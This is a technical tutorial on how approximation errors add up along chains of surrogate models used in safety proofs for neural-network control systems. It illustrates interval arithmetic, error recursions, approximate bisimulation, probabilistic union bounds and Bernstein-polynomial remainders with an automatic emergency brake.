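# How approximation errors compound along chains of surrogate models behind a safety proof

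## What a chain of surrogate models is and what makes a certificate sound

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system behaves acceptably in every situation within a stated range, including untested ones. Systems that contain a neural network are hard to verify because the network computes a complicated nonlinear function, the physical world around it often has no exact equations, and the computer that carries out the proof works with rounded numbers. Engineers therefore replace parts of the system with simpler models that they can analyse, often several in succession, and prove safety for the last one.

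A *surrogate model* is a simpler object, such as a polynomial, a linear program, a set of samples or a smaller network, that engineers analyse in place of the original. A *link* is one such replacement together with a guarantee about how the surrogate differs from the model it replaces. The *certificate* is the final result that supports the safety claim, such as a set containing every state the system can reach or a bound on the probability of a crash. It directly concerns only the last surrogate in the chain, and it holds for the original system only if each link's guarantee extends it to the model that link replaced.

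### The replacements in one example

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, analysed an automatic emergency brake. A front camera delivers a frame of 32 by 32 pixels twenty times a second. One network estimates from the frame how far away a stationary obstacle is. Another turns that estimate and the vehicle's speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. With d for the distance in metres and v for the speed in metres per second, one step of 0.05 seconds is

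d_next = d − 0.05 v

v_next = v − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u)

The controller and the vehicle (the *plant*, in control engineering) form a *closed loop* because the command changes the speed, which changes the distance, which changes the next image and so the next command. We want to know from which starting distances and speeds the vehicle always stops short of the obstacle. Getting from that question to a finished proof can involve six replacements.

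| In the real problem | In the proof | What the replacement can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and scene | A learned model that renders an image for each state | Images that the camera produces and the model does not |
| Neural network | A polynomial, or linear upper and lower bounds | The gap between these and the network's true output |
| Continuous motion | Steps of fixed length | Whatever happens within a step |
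| "Can it crash?" | A linear program that minimises the distance to the obstacle | Curved relationships that linear constraints only approximate |
| All situations | A finite sample | Rare situations |
| Real numbers | Floating-point numbers | Digits beyond roughly the sixteenth |

Few proofs need all six, but even one that looks harmless introduces error. The first equation above moves the vehicle at its initial speed for the whole step, whereas a vehicle under full braking slows down during the step and covers about 1 centimetre less. Over a complete stop from 30 metres per second, the difference comes to 0.75 metres. The modelled vehicle travels further than the real one, but because the controller also reacts to the distance, this overestimate does not guarantee that the proof is sound, and the gap still has to be bounded. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability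 of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) states its certificates only for the step-by-step system and separately describes the error set that would extend them to continuous motion.

### Reachable sets and enclosures

The *reachable set* at a given time contains every state the system can reach at that time from a given set of initial states. If Φ denotes one step of the closed loop and R_k the reachable set after k steps, then R_{k+1} = Φ(R_k). This set usually can't be computed exactly. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) point out in *POLAR* that reachability for network-controlled systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer every such question.

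Verifiers compute an *enclosure* instead, also called an over-approximation: a set guaranteed to contain every state that can really occur. Xie and Alanwar build theirs by replacing Φ at each step with a polynomial q_k and adding a set E_k that contains every error the replacement can make:

R̂_{k+1} = q_k(R̂_k) ⊕ E_k ⊇ Φ(R̂_k)

The hat marks an enclosure, and ⊕ means adding each element of one set to each element of the other. We can show by induction that each enclosure contains all the states reachable at its step. The first enclosure equals the initial set. If the enclosure at step k contains all the states reachable at that step, then applying Φ to it yields at least all the states reachable at step k + 1, and the next enclosure contains those. The enclosures don't have to be tight for this argument to hold. An enclosure's *conservatism* is the amount by which it exceeds the set it encloses.

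*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the standard definitions for a verifier. It is *sound* if every property it declares true is true, and *complete* if it declares every true property true. Enclosure methods are typically sound but incomplete. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, gives the usual reason: the computed bounds may be too loose to prove a true property.

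The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a braking controller had a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 per metre with respect to the estimated distance, an error of half a metre in that estimate could change the braking command by at most 0.1.

### Interval arithmetic and outward rounding

The simplest way to compute an enclosure is to calculate with intervals instead of numbers. The rules for a sum and a product are

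[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]

[a, b] × [c, d] = [min S, max S], where S = {ac, ad, bc, bd}

Multiplying intervals requires all four combinations of endpoints because a negative factor reverses their order. Akinwande and colleagues divide the starting states of the emergency brake into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. For the cell with distances [30, 30.6] and speeds [12, 12.3], the product in the distance equation is −0.05 × [12, 12.3] = [−0.615, −0.6]. Adding this to the starting distances gives [30, 30.6] + [−0.615, −0.6] = [29.385, 30]. Every vehicle that starts in this cell has a distance in that range one step later.

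Suppose the computer stores each result to one decimal place. Ordinary rounding to the nearest value turns the product into [−0.6, −0.6] and the sum into [29.4, 30]. A vehicle that starts at 30 metres and 12.3 metres per second ends the step at 29.385 metres, which is outside the computed interval, so the interval no longer encloses every case. *Outward rounding* prevents this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The product becomes [−0.7, −0.6] and the sum [29.3, 30], which is wider than necessary but contains every case. Real hardware keeps many more digits, so the adjustment is tiny. In *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) move each bound outward by one unit in the last place that the number format holds.

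Interval arithmetic gives safe bounds, but they can be too wide because it treats repeated occurrences of a variable as unrelated. In the standard example, given by Howard and colleagues, x − x evaluates to [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1]. *Validated Numerics for Pedestrians* (Tucker, 2005) presents the theorem that makes such bounds usable. The interval evaluation of a function always contains the function's true range, and if every sub-expression has a finite Lipschitz constant, the overestimate shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the input interval. Verifiers therefore cut a set of initial states into small cells, and more computing time often reduces the conservatism.

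These techniques come from *validated numerics*, which computes ranges guaranteed to contain the exact answer, accounting for rounding errors. According to Hansen and Walster's recollection in *Ramon E. Moore (1929–2015)* (2016), Moore conceived interval analysis in 1958, and his 1966 book made it a discipline. Rump (2010) traces interval operations to 1931 and outward-rounded bounds to Teruo Sunaga's 1956 master's thesis in Tokyo.

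### What a link can guarantee

Links in the chain differ in what they guarantee about the original. The strongest guarantee is *containment*: for every input x in the stated domain, the original's output f(x) lies in the set F(x) that the surrogate allows. The surrogate can do everything the original does, and usually more. So if the surrogate can never do something, such as crash, neither can the original. But a crash in the surrogate doesn't prove that the original can crash, because it may come from a behaviour that the original lacks.

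A *distance bound* has the form |f(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε for every x in a domain D. Adding the interval [−ε, ε] to the surrogate p turns this bound into containment, since f(x) then lies in p(x) + [−ε, ε] for every x in D. Huang and colleagues do this by pairing a polynomial with a remainder interval, a combination known as a *Taylor model*. An engineer who verifies p without ε has proved something about p, not f. The bound is also guaranteed only inside D. A polynomial with a guaranteed error for speeds up to 30 metres per second has no guarantee at 31, so the proof must show that the system never leaves the domain.

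Sometimes the best available statement is a *probabilistic bound*, for example that the error stays below ε in at least 99% of situations drawn from a distribution P. Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out data to compute such a bound for new samples. A certificate that relies on the bound is limited to the same percentage and distribution. In the remaining 1% of situations the error can have any size, and if P contains only daytime driving, the bound does not apply to driving at night.

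In practice, many links have none of these and rest only on a test in which the surrogate's average error was small. Such a test helps in choosing between surrogates, but it doesn't guarantee the link. Howard and colleagues give an example, a small network trained to solve a differential equation on the interval from 0 to 1. At the 50 training points, the amount by which the network failed to satisfy the equation had a root-mean-square of about 0.019. Interval arithmetic over 10,000 subintervals then gave a bound of 0.077 that holds at every point, four times the measured average. The error was largest at 0 and 1, which the training points missed because they ran only from 0.01 to 0.99.

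Akinwande and colleagues' model of the emergency brake's colour camera is more faithful than the generative network used before. It scores 0.823 on a standard index of structural similarity to held-out frames (identical images score 1), against 0.489 for the earlier network. But the frames came from a simulator, and Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the surrogate system and that no formal guarantee relates the model to the camera it replaces.

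Errors measured at sample points can be turned into a bound if the function's Lipschitz constant is known. Huang and colleagues compare a polynomial with a network's activation function at evenly spaced points, take the largest error, and add the Lipschitz constant times the spacing to cover any larger error between the points. This constant is easy to find for the activation function of a single neuron, but nobody has one for a camera looking at a street.

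### Loose links and invalid links

A link in the chain can be loose or invalid. A *loose* link has a true error bound that is larger than necessary, which makes the proof harder to complete but does not weaken a proof that succeeds. An *invalid* link has a false error bound or none at all. It may make the proof easier to complete, but the completed proof is then worthless as evidence about the original. Using a sound verifier does not fix this, because its soundness applies only to the surrogate it was given.

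Rump gives an example in which one link in the chain fails and every later step is correct. Emden's equation, which models a heated metal band, is known to have only one non-trivial solution on a rectangle, and that solution is symmetric about the centre. Rump replaced the continuous equation with a grid of 64 by 32 intervals and computed a solution of the grid equations, with rigorous bounds and a proof that it is unique within them. This solution is far from symmetric, so it cannot be near the solution of the original problem. The proof is correct for the grid equations, but it would mislead anyone who applied it to the metal band.

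A tight result is not evidence that a link is valid. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the camera with a model that renders exactly one image for each state. This gives bounds on the safety margin that are 1.9 to 69 times tighter than those from a model that also takes random inputs. Part of the gain comes from excluding images that the real camera would never produce. But with only one image per state, the model cannot represent changes in lighting or weather, so where those occur it cannot include all the images the camera produces.

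The yearly competition for neural network verifiers penalises incorrect answers but not inconclusive ones. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that give 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for an incorrect answer. However, the organisers generally do not know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can escape the penalty if no competitor finds one.

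Verifiers sometimes produce false proofs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, published in 2025, ran general software verifiers on a benchmark of neural network programs with known answers. Most verdicts were inconclusive, and 3% were wrong. One tool, PeSCo, wrongly declared programs safe at a rate of about 17%.

### Reading PROVEN and UNKNOWN

Xie and Alanwar's method returns PROVEN when the enclosures satisfy the specification, and UNKNOWN otherwise. PROVEN implies safety because the enclosure contains the true reachable set, so if the enclosure misses the obstacle, the reachable set does too. UNKNOWN doesn't imply that the system is unsafe, because the enclosure may touch the obstacle only with a part that no real state occupies. The method can therefore return UNKNOWN for safe systems with loose enclosures as well as for unsafe systems. According to Rump,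 verification methods in general test sufficient conditions, so a failed test supports no conclusion.

Geng and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a cell of initial states stays unknown. The cell may be mixed, with both safe and unsafe states, so no enclosure could settle it as a whole. Alternatively, its states may be all safe or all unsafe, but the enclosure is too wide to prove it. Splitting the cell can help in both cases, but the best place to cut differs, and one cannot tell from the verdict which case applies.

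In the emergency brake benchmark, the verdict UNKNOWN covered both safe and unsafe cells. An earlier verifier by Cai, Fan and Bak, working with a greyscale camera model, left 3,868 of the 10,000 cells undecided. Akinwande and colleagues later decided all of them on the same model, using about 1,030 hours of GPU time. The count of verified cells rose from 2,669 to 6,536, and the count of cells containing an unsafe trajectory rose from 3,463 to 3,464. All but one of the undecided cells were therefore safe within that model, and the earlier verifier had been too conservative to prove it. Nobody could have inferred this from the earlier verdicts, and a reader who took UNKNOWN to mean "probably fine" would have accepted one cell from which the modelled vehicle crashes. On the colour version of the benchmark, 1,825 cells remain undecided, 1,822 of them only because the procedure has not reached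 them yet.

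## Stating what each replacement guarantees and adding up the errors

To judge a certificate, we need to know how much the last surrogate can differ from the original system. That requires a written guarantee for every link and a rule for combining the guarantees. We describe each link with five entries, shown in the table with illustrative figures for a polynomial that replaces the emergency brake's braking network.

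| Entry | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The inputs for which the guarantee holds | Distances from 0 to 60 m, speeds from 0 to 30 m/s |
| Norm | The measure of the error | Absolute difference in the braking command |
| Size | The largest possible error | 0.01 |
| Kind | Containment, distance bound, probabilistic bound or test result | Distance bound |
| Direction | Which model can reproduce the other's behaviour | The polynomial ± 0.01 allows every command the network gives |

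A *norm* turns an error with several components into one number. An error of 0.3 in distance and 0.4 in speed has size 0.4 if we take the largest component and 0.5 if we take the Euclidean length. Both norms are common, and we have to convert bounds to the same norm before adding them. In n dimensions the Euclidean length can be up to √n times the largest component, so a bound of 0.01 on each of 100 components allows a Euclidean error of 0.1.

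Errors must also refer to the same quantity before we add them. In the earlier Lipschitz example, an error of half a metre in the estimated distance could change the braking command by 0.1. The polynomial's error adds 0.01, for a total of 0.11. Only the second term of the vehicle's deceleration, 2.53 + 5.40u, depends on the command u, so the speed can be wrong by up to 0.05 × 5.40 × 0.11 ≈ 0.03 metres per second after one step.

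### Joining enclosures

Containment is the easiest guarantee to pass on, because if A ⊆ B, then F(A) ⊆ F(B). Every element of F(A) is the image of an element of A, which also belongs to B. The induction over time steps in the previous section used this fact, and the same argument works along the components within one step.

Let f_1, …, f_n be the components in the order in which the signal passes through them, and let F_i be a surrogate with f_i(x) ∈ F_i(x) for every x in the domain D_i. Write A_i for the true set of values after component i and B_i for the computed enclosure, with A_0 = B_0. If A_{i−1} ⊆ B_{i−1} ⊆ D_i, then

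A_i = f_i(A_{i−1}) ⊆ F_i(A_{i−1}) ⊆ F_i(B_{i−1}) = B_i

So the enclosure after the last component contains every true output. The condition B_{i−1} ⊆ D_i is the domain check, which the verifier must do on the enclosure because the true set is unknown. A loose error bound early in the chain can therefore make a later domain check fail, by widening the enclosure beyond the domain where the next surrogate has a guarantee.

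The induction uses only each surrogate's containment guarantee. Xie and Alanwar similarly observe that any polynomial with a correct error radius keeps their method sound, and that the choice of polynomial affects only the size of the radius. An engineer can therefore replace one surrogate with a better one without changing the rest of the argument.

Each further source of error adds another set to the sum. For example, extending Xie and Alanwar's certificates to continuous motion would mean adding, at each step, a set that contains every possible difference between the true motion and the result of their integration formula. Their formula is fourth-order, so this difference shrinks with the fifth power of the step length, and halving the step divides it by about 32. The added set covers only the instants at which steps end, so ruling out collisions between those instants would require another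 enclosure for the times within each step.

### How a distance error grows from step to step

With a distance bound, the surrogate follows a single path and we have to work out how far the original can be from it. Let x_k be the original's state after k steps and x̂_k the surrogate's, with x_{k+1} = f(x_k) and x̂_{k+1} = p(x̂_k). Suppose that |f(x) − p(x)| ≤ ε throughout a domain D and that f has Lipschitz constant L. If e(k) bounds the error after k steps, then

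|x_{k+1} − x̂_{k+1}| ≤ |f(x_k) − f(x̂_k)| + |f(x̂_k) − p(x̂_k)| ≤ L·e(k) + ε

The system stretches the inherited error by at most L, and the surrogate adds a new error of at most ε. This gives the recursion e(k+1) ≤ L·e(k) + ε. Starting from e(0) = 0, we get ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two, and after K steps

e(K) ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^{K−1}) = ε(L^K − 1)/(L − 1)

For L = 1 the sum is simply Kε. If the two models start at slightly different states, the bound grows by L^K·e(0).

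| Steps | L = 1.2 | L = 1 | L = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.074 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.20 | 0.049 |
| 40 | 73 | 0.40 | 0.050 |

All the entries use ε = 0.01. In the L = 1.2 column, the error from the first step has grown to about 0.32 by step 20, while the error from the last step is still 0.01. A more accurate surrogate helps little here, because halving ε halves the final error, but the error doubles again in fewer than four more steps.

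For L = 0.8, the error cannot exceed 0.05. Each step removes a fifth of the inherited error and adds 0.01, and these amounts are equal when the error is 0.05. In general, the limit is ε/(1 − L). A system with L below 1 is called *contracting* because it brings any two states closer together at every step, which keeps the accumulated error bounded.

The derivation applies ε at the surrogate's state x̂_k, so the surrogate must stay inside D. It also requires the original's Lipschitz constant, but often only the surrogate's is known. Inserting p(x_k) instead of f(x̂_k) gives the same recursion with the surrogate's constant, but it applies ε at the original's state, so D must contain every point within e(k) of the surrogate's path.

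Using a single constant L can also give a very loose bound. One example is the emergency brake under full braking, with an error of up to 0.01 per step in both distance and speed. The distance equation alone gives L = 1.05 in the largest-component norm, because an error in speed adds 0.05 of itself to the error in distance. With u = 1 the deceleration is 2.53 + 5.40 = 7.93 metres per second squared, so a stop from 30 metres per second takes 76 steps, and the recursion bounds the error at about 8 metres. Tracking the two errors separately gives a speed error that grows by at most 0.01 a step and a distance error of at most about 2.2 metres. Both bounds are correct, but the larger one could make the proof fail.

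### What incremental stability contributes

Control theorists express contraction over whole trajectories. Pola, Girard and Tabuada (2007), in *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for nonlinear control systems*, use a property called *incremental global asymptotic stability*. For two trajectories that start at x and y and receive the same inputs, it requires

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ β(|x − y|, t)

where β increases with the initial distance and falls to zero as time passes. The trajectories need not settle anywhere, but they must approach each other.

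Pola and colleagues prove that every system with this property has a symbolic model of any chosen precision, in which grid points stand for regions of the state space. The model is finite if the state space is bounded. Our recursion shows why rounding to the grid does not push the error past the chosen precision. Rounding each new state to a grid with spacing η adds an error of at most η/2 in each coordinate. If one step shrinks distances by a factor of 0.8, an error that starts within 0.05 stays within 0.05 as long as 0.8 × 0.05 + η/2 ≤ 0.05, which allows a spacing of up to 0.02. Their construction also replaces the continuous set of inputs with a countable one, which adds a similar error.

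A persistent input error causes a state error with a similar limit. Belamfedel Alaoui, Saharsh and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems*, consider a system with constant L below 1 for the state and M for the input. If the input is always wrong by at most r, the resulting state error never exceeds Mr/(1 − L), which is the limit of the recursion with ε = Mr. Their version for linear systems requires only that the eigenvalues of the matrix A lie inside the unit circle. However, its formula divides by 1 − |A|, so the bound is usable only when the norm |A| is also below 1, which the eigenvalue condition does not ensure.

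### Approximate simulation and bisimulation

The recursion compares two deterministic models. Many surrogates can move to several states from the same one, and then it is unclear which pair of paths to compare. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, solved this by relaxing an older idea from computer science. A relation R between states of the original and states of the surrogate is an *approximate simulation relation* with precision δ if every pair (x, x̂) in R satisfies two conditions:

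- the observed outputs of x and x̂ differ by at most δ;
- for every move of the original from x to some x′, the surrogate has a move with the same label from x̂ to some x̂′ such that (x′, x̂′) is again in R.

If every initial state of the original has a partner in R, the surrogate approximately simulates the original. By induction, the surrogate can then follow any run of the original and stay within δ at every step. An *approximate bisimulation* also requires that the original can follow the surrogate. When δ = 0, the two definitions reduce to exact simulation and exact bisimulation.

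Here δ bounds the error over the whole run, whereas ε was the new error in one step. When L is below 1, the recursion gives a δ for a given ε. With L = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, let R contain all pairs of states at most 0.05 apart. After one step, the two states in a pair are at most 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.05 apart, so the new pair is also in R. With L = 1.2, no distance δ works, because 1.2δ + 0.01 exceeds δ for every δ.

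For more complicated systems, Girard and Pappas look for a *simulation function* V(x, x̂). V is always at least the distance between the two outputs, and for every move of the original, the surrogate has a move that does not increase V. The pairs with V ≤ δ then form a relation with precision δ. Finding a simulation function is similar to finding a Lyapunov function, the usual tool for proving stability. For linear systems, an engineer can find a simulation function by solving matrix equations.

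Precisions add up along a chain. Suppose model B simulates model A with precision δ_1 and model C simulates B with precision δ_2. Each move of A has a matching move in B, which in turn has a matching move in C. By the triangle inequality, the outputs of A and C differ by at most δ_1 + δ_2. Girard and Pappas point out that this is not transitivity in the usual sense, because the precision gets worse with each link. Four links, each with precision 0.05, guarantee a precision of 0.2, so quoting only the last link's precision understates the error.

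Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues add a second quantity μ, the amount by which the inputs of the two models may differ. It matters for systems made of connected parts, such as rooms that exchange heat, where a surrogate for one room feeds a slightly wrong temperature to the next. The mismatches μ add up along the chain of surrogates, as the output errors do.

Saharsh, Belamfedel Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Stochastic Interconnected Systems*, extend this to systems with random noise. They add a third quantity ϱ, the probability that a step of one model fails to match a step of the other, and prove that all three add along a chain:

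(ε, μ, ϱ) followed by (ε′, μ′, ϱ′) gives (ε + ε′, μ + μ′, ϱ + ϱ′)

In this notation ε is the precision that we called δ. Their first link replaces the noisy system with its noise-free counterpart, which makes the remaining links deterministic. Mallik, Soudjani and colleagues (2017) used a similar step in *Compositional Construction of Finite State Abstractions for Stochastic Control Systems*, but bounded the mean squared distance. Saharsh and colleagues bound the q-th moment of the distance d between a noisy and a noise-free run, so that (E[d^q])^{1/q} ≤ ϑ for a chosen q. Their bound covers q = 1, the plain average, whereas an earlier bound required q of at least 2. Their sharper estimate assumes that the noise-free dynamics are contracting and affine in the state, but a closed loop with a neural controller will rarely be affine.

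For this link, ϱ = 0 means that the bound on the moment holds with certainty, but a single noisy run may still deviate by more than ϑ. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a deviation of at least a is at most (ϑ/a)^q. With ϑ = 0.05, the probability that a run is 0.5 or more away at a given time is at most 10% for q = 1 and 1% for q = 2. A claim about individual runs requires this conversion and a correspondingly larger error.

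### The direction of a link

For a safety claim, as with containment, the surrogate has to be able to follow the original. A claim that a goal is reachable can need the opposite. Suppose we want to show that a robot can get to its charging station. A surrogate with extra behaviours might get there by a turn too tight for the real robot, so the original has to be able to follow the surrogate. If the claim is instead that every run reaches the goal, an enclosure works as it does for safety, because once the whole enclosure lies inside the goal region, every real run has arrived.

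Designing a controller raises both questions, since the controller must work on the original and the designer wants to know whether one exists at all. Pola and colleagues point out that an earlier method guaranteed simulation in only one direction, so the lack of a controller for the surrogate did not show that the original had none. Saharsh and colleagues give the same reason for proving bisimulation, but agree that one-way inclusion is enough to verify safety. An engineer who only wants to verify the safety of a finished controller can therefore skip the harder proof of bisimulation.

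### Enlarging the unsafe set before the proof

If the surrogate simulates the original with precision δ, every state the original reaches is within δ of one the surrogate reaches. *Reach* denotes the reachable set over all times and N(Y, δ) the set of points within δ of Y. Then

Reach(original) ⊆ N(Reach(surrogate), δ)

*Approximate Bisimulation and Discretization of Hybrid CSP* (2016) concludes that the original is safe if the surrogate's reachable set stays more than δ away from the unsafe set. The simplest way to prove this is to enlarge the unsafe set by δ at the start and show that the surrogate avoids the enlarged set. For the emergency brake, the unsafe states have d ≤ 0. If the total error in the distance d is 0.2 metres, the proof must show that the surrogate keeps d above 0.2 metres. Proving only that the surrogate keeps d above 0 would not rule out a crash by the actual vehicle.

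When the error grows with time, the margin can grow with it. In the L = 1.2 column of the table, a margin of 0.074 is enough at step 5, but step 20 needs 1.87. Using the 1.87 margin at every step would be sound but needlessly strict. If the verifier has already added an error to the enclosure as a remainder, the margin should not include it too.

Girard and Pappas show that the larger a system's safety margin, the smaller and cruder the surrogate that can prove it safe. They took a linear system with 100 state variables and six unstable dimensions, and built two surrogates. One kept only the six unstable dimensions, and its error bound was so large that the proof failed, although the system was safe. The other had ten dimensions and a smaller error, and the proof succeeded. Computing the reachable set of the full system took 51 seconds on a 700 MHz Pentium 3, while the whole procedure with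 the ten-dimensional surrogate took about 4 seconds.

Girard's *Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (2010) applies the margin to controller design for a voltage converter. The converter's state had to stay in the square [1.1, 1.6] × [5.4, 5.9], and the surrogate had precision 0.05. Girard shrank the square by 0.05 on every side, which leaves 64% of its area, and designed a controller that keeps the surrogate inside the smaller square. The matching controller then keeps the converter inside the full square. For the task of reaching the original square, he used a surrogate of precision 0.1 and shrank the target to 36% of its area. Otherwise the surrogate could arrive just inside the edge while the converter was still outside.

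Because his surrogate is bisimilar to the converter, Girard can also bound how much the margin restricts the controller. He solves the surrogate problem again with the safe set enlarged by the error. The resulting controller permits at least everything that the best controller for the converter permits. If the enlarged problem had no solution, then no controller could keep the converter in the original set, a conclusion that a one-way link between surrogate and converter would not support.

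Sometimes the error bound depends on how the surrogate behaves. *Approximate abstractions of control systems with an application to aggregation* (Smith, Arcak and Zamani, 2018) replaces a linear system with an approximate one that has fewer states. The mismatch between them, multiplied by the surrogate's state, acts as a disturbance on the error, and a feedback controller keeps its effect small. If the surrogate stays in a set, the original stays in that set enlarged by the error bound. But the bound holds only while the disturbance stays within a specified limit, so the surrogate's controller has to enforce that limit. That controller checks the limit only at sampling instants, so the method also needs a bound on how much the disturbance can change between them.

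### Adding up probabilities

Let α_i be the largest probability with which link i can fail, and let N be the number of links that fail in a given run. Whenever any link fails, N is at least 1. The probability of that event is therefore at most the average of N, and the average of N is the sum of the individual failure probabilities:

P(some link fails) ≤ E[N] ≤ α_1 + … + α_n

This *union bound* needs no assumption about how the failures are related. If two links each hold with probability 99%, both hold with probability at least 98%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a slightly higher figure, 98.01%, but this assumes that the failures are independent, which is seldom true of links that share a camera or a training set.

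The same sum applies across time steps when each guarantee covers only one step. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses a learned model to predict a system's path and bounds the prediction error separately at each step. Since the errors can be correlated in any way, the basic method for covering the whole path is the union bound. If each step's bound holds with 99% probability, the union bound guarantees only 80% over twenty steps and nothing over a hundred. Guaranteeing 99% over twenty steps requires 99.95% at each step. The paper also uses a less conservative bound, due to Cleaveland and colleagues, that covers the time series as a whole.

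A proof often combines one statistical link with deterministic ones. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the error of a perception network statistically and feeds the bound into a reachability analysis. The reachability analysis proves an implication: if the perception error stays within its bound, the system is safe. Hence

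P(safe) ≥ P(perception error stays within its bound)

If the right-hand side is at least 99%, the certificate guarantees only a 99% probability of safety, however rigorous the other links are. The true probability may be higher, because a larger error doesn't always cause a crash, but the proof doesn't cover those cases.

The guarantee also depends on what the 99% refers to. If it applies to a whole emergency stop, at most 1% of stops lack a guarantee. If it applies to one camera frame, a stop from 30 metres per second uses 76 frames, and the union bound guarantees safety for only 24% of such stops.

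## Replacing a network or a plant model with a simpler function

The first step in many chains is to replace a neural network, or the equations of the plant, with a function that is easier to analyse. An engineer fits a function p to the original f over a region and then computes a *remainder*, an interval proven to contain f(x) − p(x) for every x in the region. The fitting method need not be rigorous, because the remainder bounds the error of whatever p it produces. *Rigorous uniform approximation of D-finite functions using Chebyshev expansions* (2014), for example, presents one algorithm that computes a polynomial and a second that proves an error bound for it.

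### Bernstein polynomials and their theoretical bound

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, replaced a whole neural controller with a Bernstein polynomial. For a function f on the interval from 0 to 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree n is

B_n(x) = Σ f(k/n) · C(n, k) · x^k · (1 − x)^{n−k}, summed over k = 0, …, n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Building it takes n + 1 evaluations of f at evenly spaced points and no derivatives. It therefore works for networks with the common ReLU activation function, max(0, x), which has a kink at zero.

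The factor that multiplies f(k/n) is the probability of k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability x. So B_n(x) is an average of values of f, with most of the weight on points k/n close to x. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the error at x is at most L times the average distance between k/n and x. That average is at most the standard deviation of k/n, which is √(x(1 − x)/n) and never exceeds 1/(2√n). Hence

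|B_n(x) − f(x)| ≤ L/(2√n)

On an interval of width w, the bound becomes Lw/(2√n). For m inputs, each with its own degree n_j, √(1/n_1 + … + 1/n_m) replaces 1/√n, and w is the largest width. An engineer can compute this bound before building the polynomial, but it is often much too loose.

### A worked example with samples

Take a controller that brakes fully at a distance of 10 metres, eases off in a straight line, and stops braking at 15 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres its command is u(d) = max(0, (15 − d)/5), with Lipschitz constant 0.2 per metre. Writing t = (d − 10)/10 turns this into max(0, 1 − 2t) on the interval from 0 to 1. The Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 uses the commands at t = 0, 1/2 and 1, which are 1, 0 and 0, so only the first term remains:

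B_2 = (1 − t)²

The error is t² up to t = 1/2 and (1 − t)² after that. It peaks at 0.25, at a distance of 15 metres. The theoretical bound is 0.2 × 10/(2√2) ≈ 0.71.

We know the true error here only because the controller has a simple formula. With a real network, an engineer can compare the two functions at chosen points. If they divide the range into ten 1-metre intervals and check each midpoint, the largest error they find is 0.2025, at 14.5 and 15.5 metres. A remainder of ±0.2025 would be too small, since the error at 15 metres is 0.25. More samples would bring the figure closer to 0.25, but a finite set of samples can't prove a bound on its own, because the network could have a narrow spike between two of them.

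A Lipschitz constant limits how high such a spike can be. In an interval of width h, every point lies within h/2 of the midpoint. Over that distance the controller changes by at most Lh/2. So does the polynomial, because a Bernstein polynomial in one variable is never steeper than the function it approximates. The difference between the two therefore changes by at most Lh, which gives

true error ≤ largest error at the midpoints + L·h

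| Intervals | Largest sampled error | L·h | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2025 | 0.2 | 0.4025 |
| 100 | 0.2450 | 0.02 | 0.2650 |
| 1,000 | 0.2495 | 0.002 | 0.2515 |

The proof fails if L is too small. With L = 0.04 instead of 0.2, the ten-interval calculation gives 0.2425, which is below the true error. An L estimated from the steepness between samples could be too low, so Huang and colleagues compute it from the network's weights. They multiply the norms of the weight matrices, with an extra factor of 1/4 for each layer of sigmoids (the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^{−x})), and tighten the result using the range of inputs each layer can receive.

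With several inputs, the cells are boxes and h is the length of a box's diagonal. The published proof has a gap in this case because it assumes that the polynomial still has the Lipschitz constant L. For example, the function √(x² + y²) on the unit square has L = 1, but its Bernstein polynomial of degree 1 in each variable is x + y − (2 − √2)xy, which has a slope of √2 at the origin. With m inputs, √m·L is always a valid Lipschitz constant for the polynomial. Using it changes the term L·h to L·h·(1 + √m)/2, which is 1.5 times as large for four inputs.

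Knowing the sign of the error can halve the width of the remainder. A function that curves upwards, such as our controller, is never above its Bernstein polynomial. The remainder can therefore be [−0.25, 0] instead of [−0.25, 0.25]. *POLAR-Express* (2023), which approximates each activation function separately, uses this for ReLUs.

### The cost of the sampling proof

To keep the term L·h below δ, Huang and colleagues divide each of m inputs of width w into about L·w·√m/δ cells. With L = 10, δ = 0.001 and two inputs of width 0.2, that is about 2,800 cells per input, or 8 million evaluations in total. Four such inputs would need about 2.6 × 10^14 evaluations.

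The experiments used systems with two to four state variables. On the first system, ReachNN took 3,184 seconds to prove that the system reaches its goal with a ReLU controller. Sherlock, a tool that accepts only ReLU networks, took 41 seconds. But ReachNN also completed the proof for a controller that mixed ReLU and tanh activations, which neither Sherlock nor the third tool in the comparison could handle.

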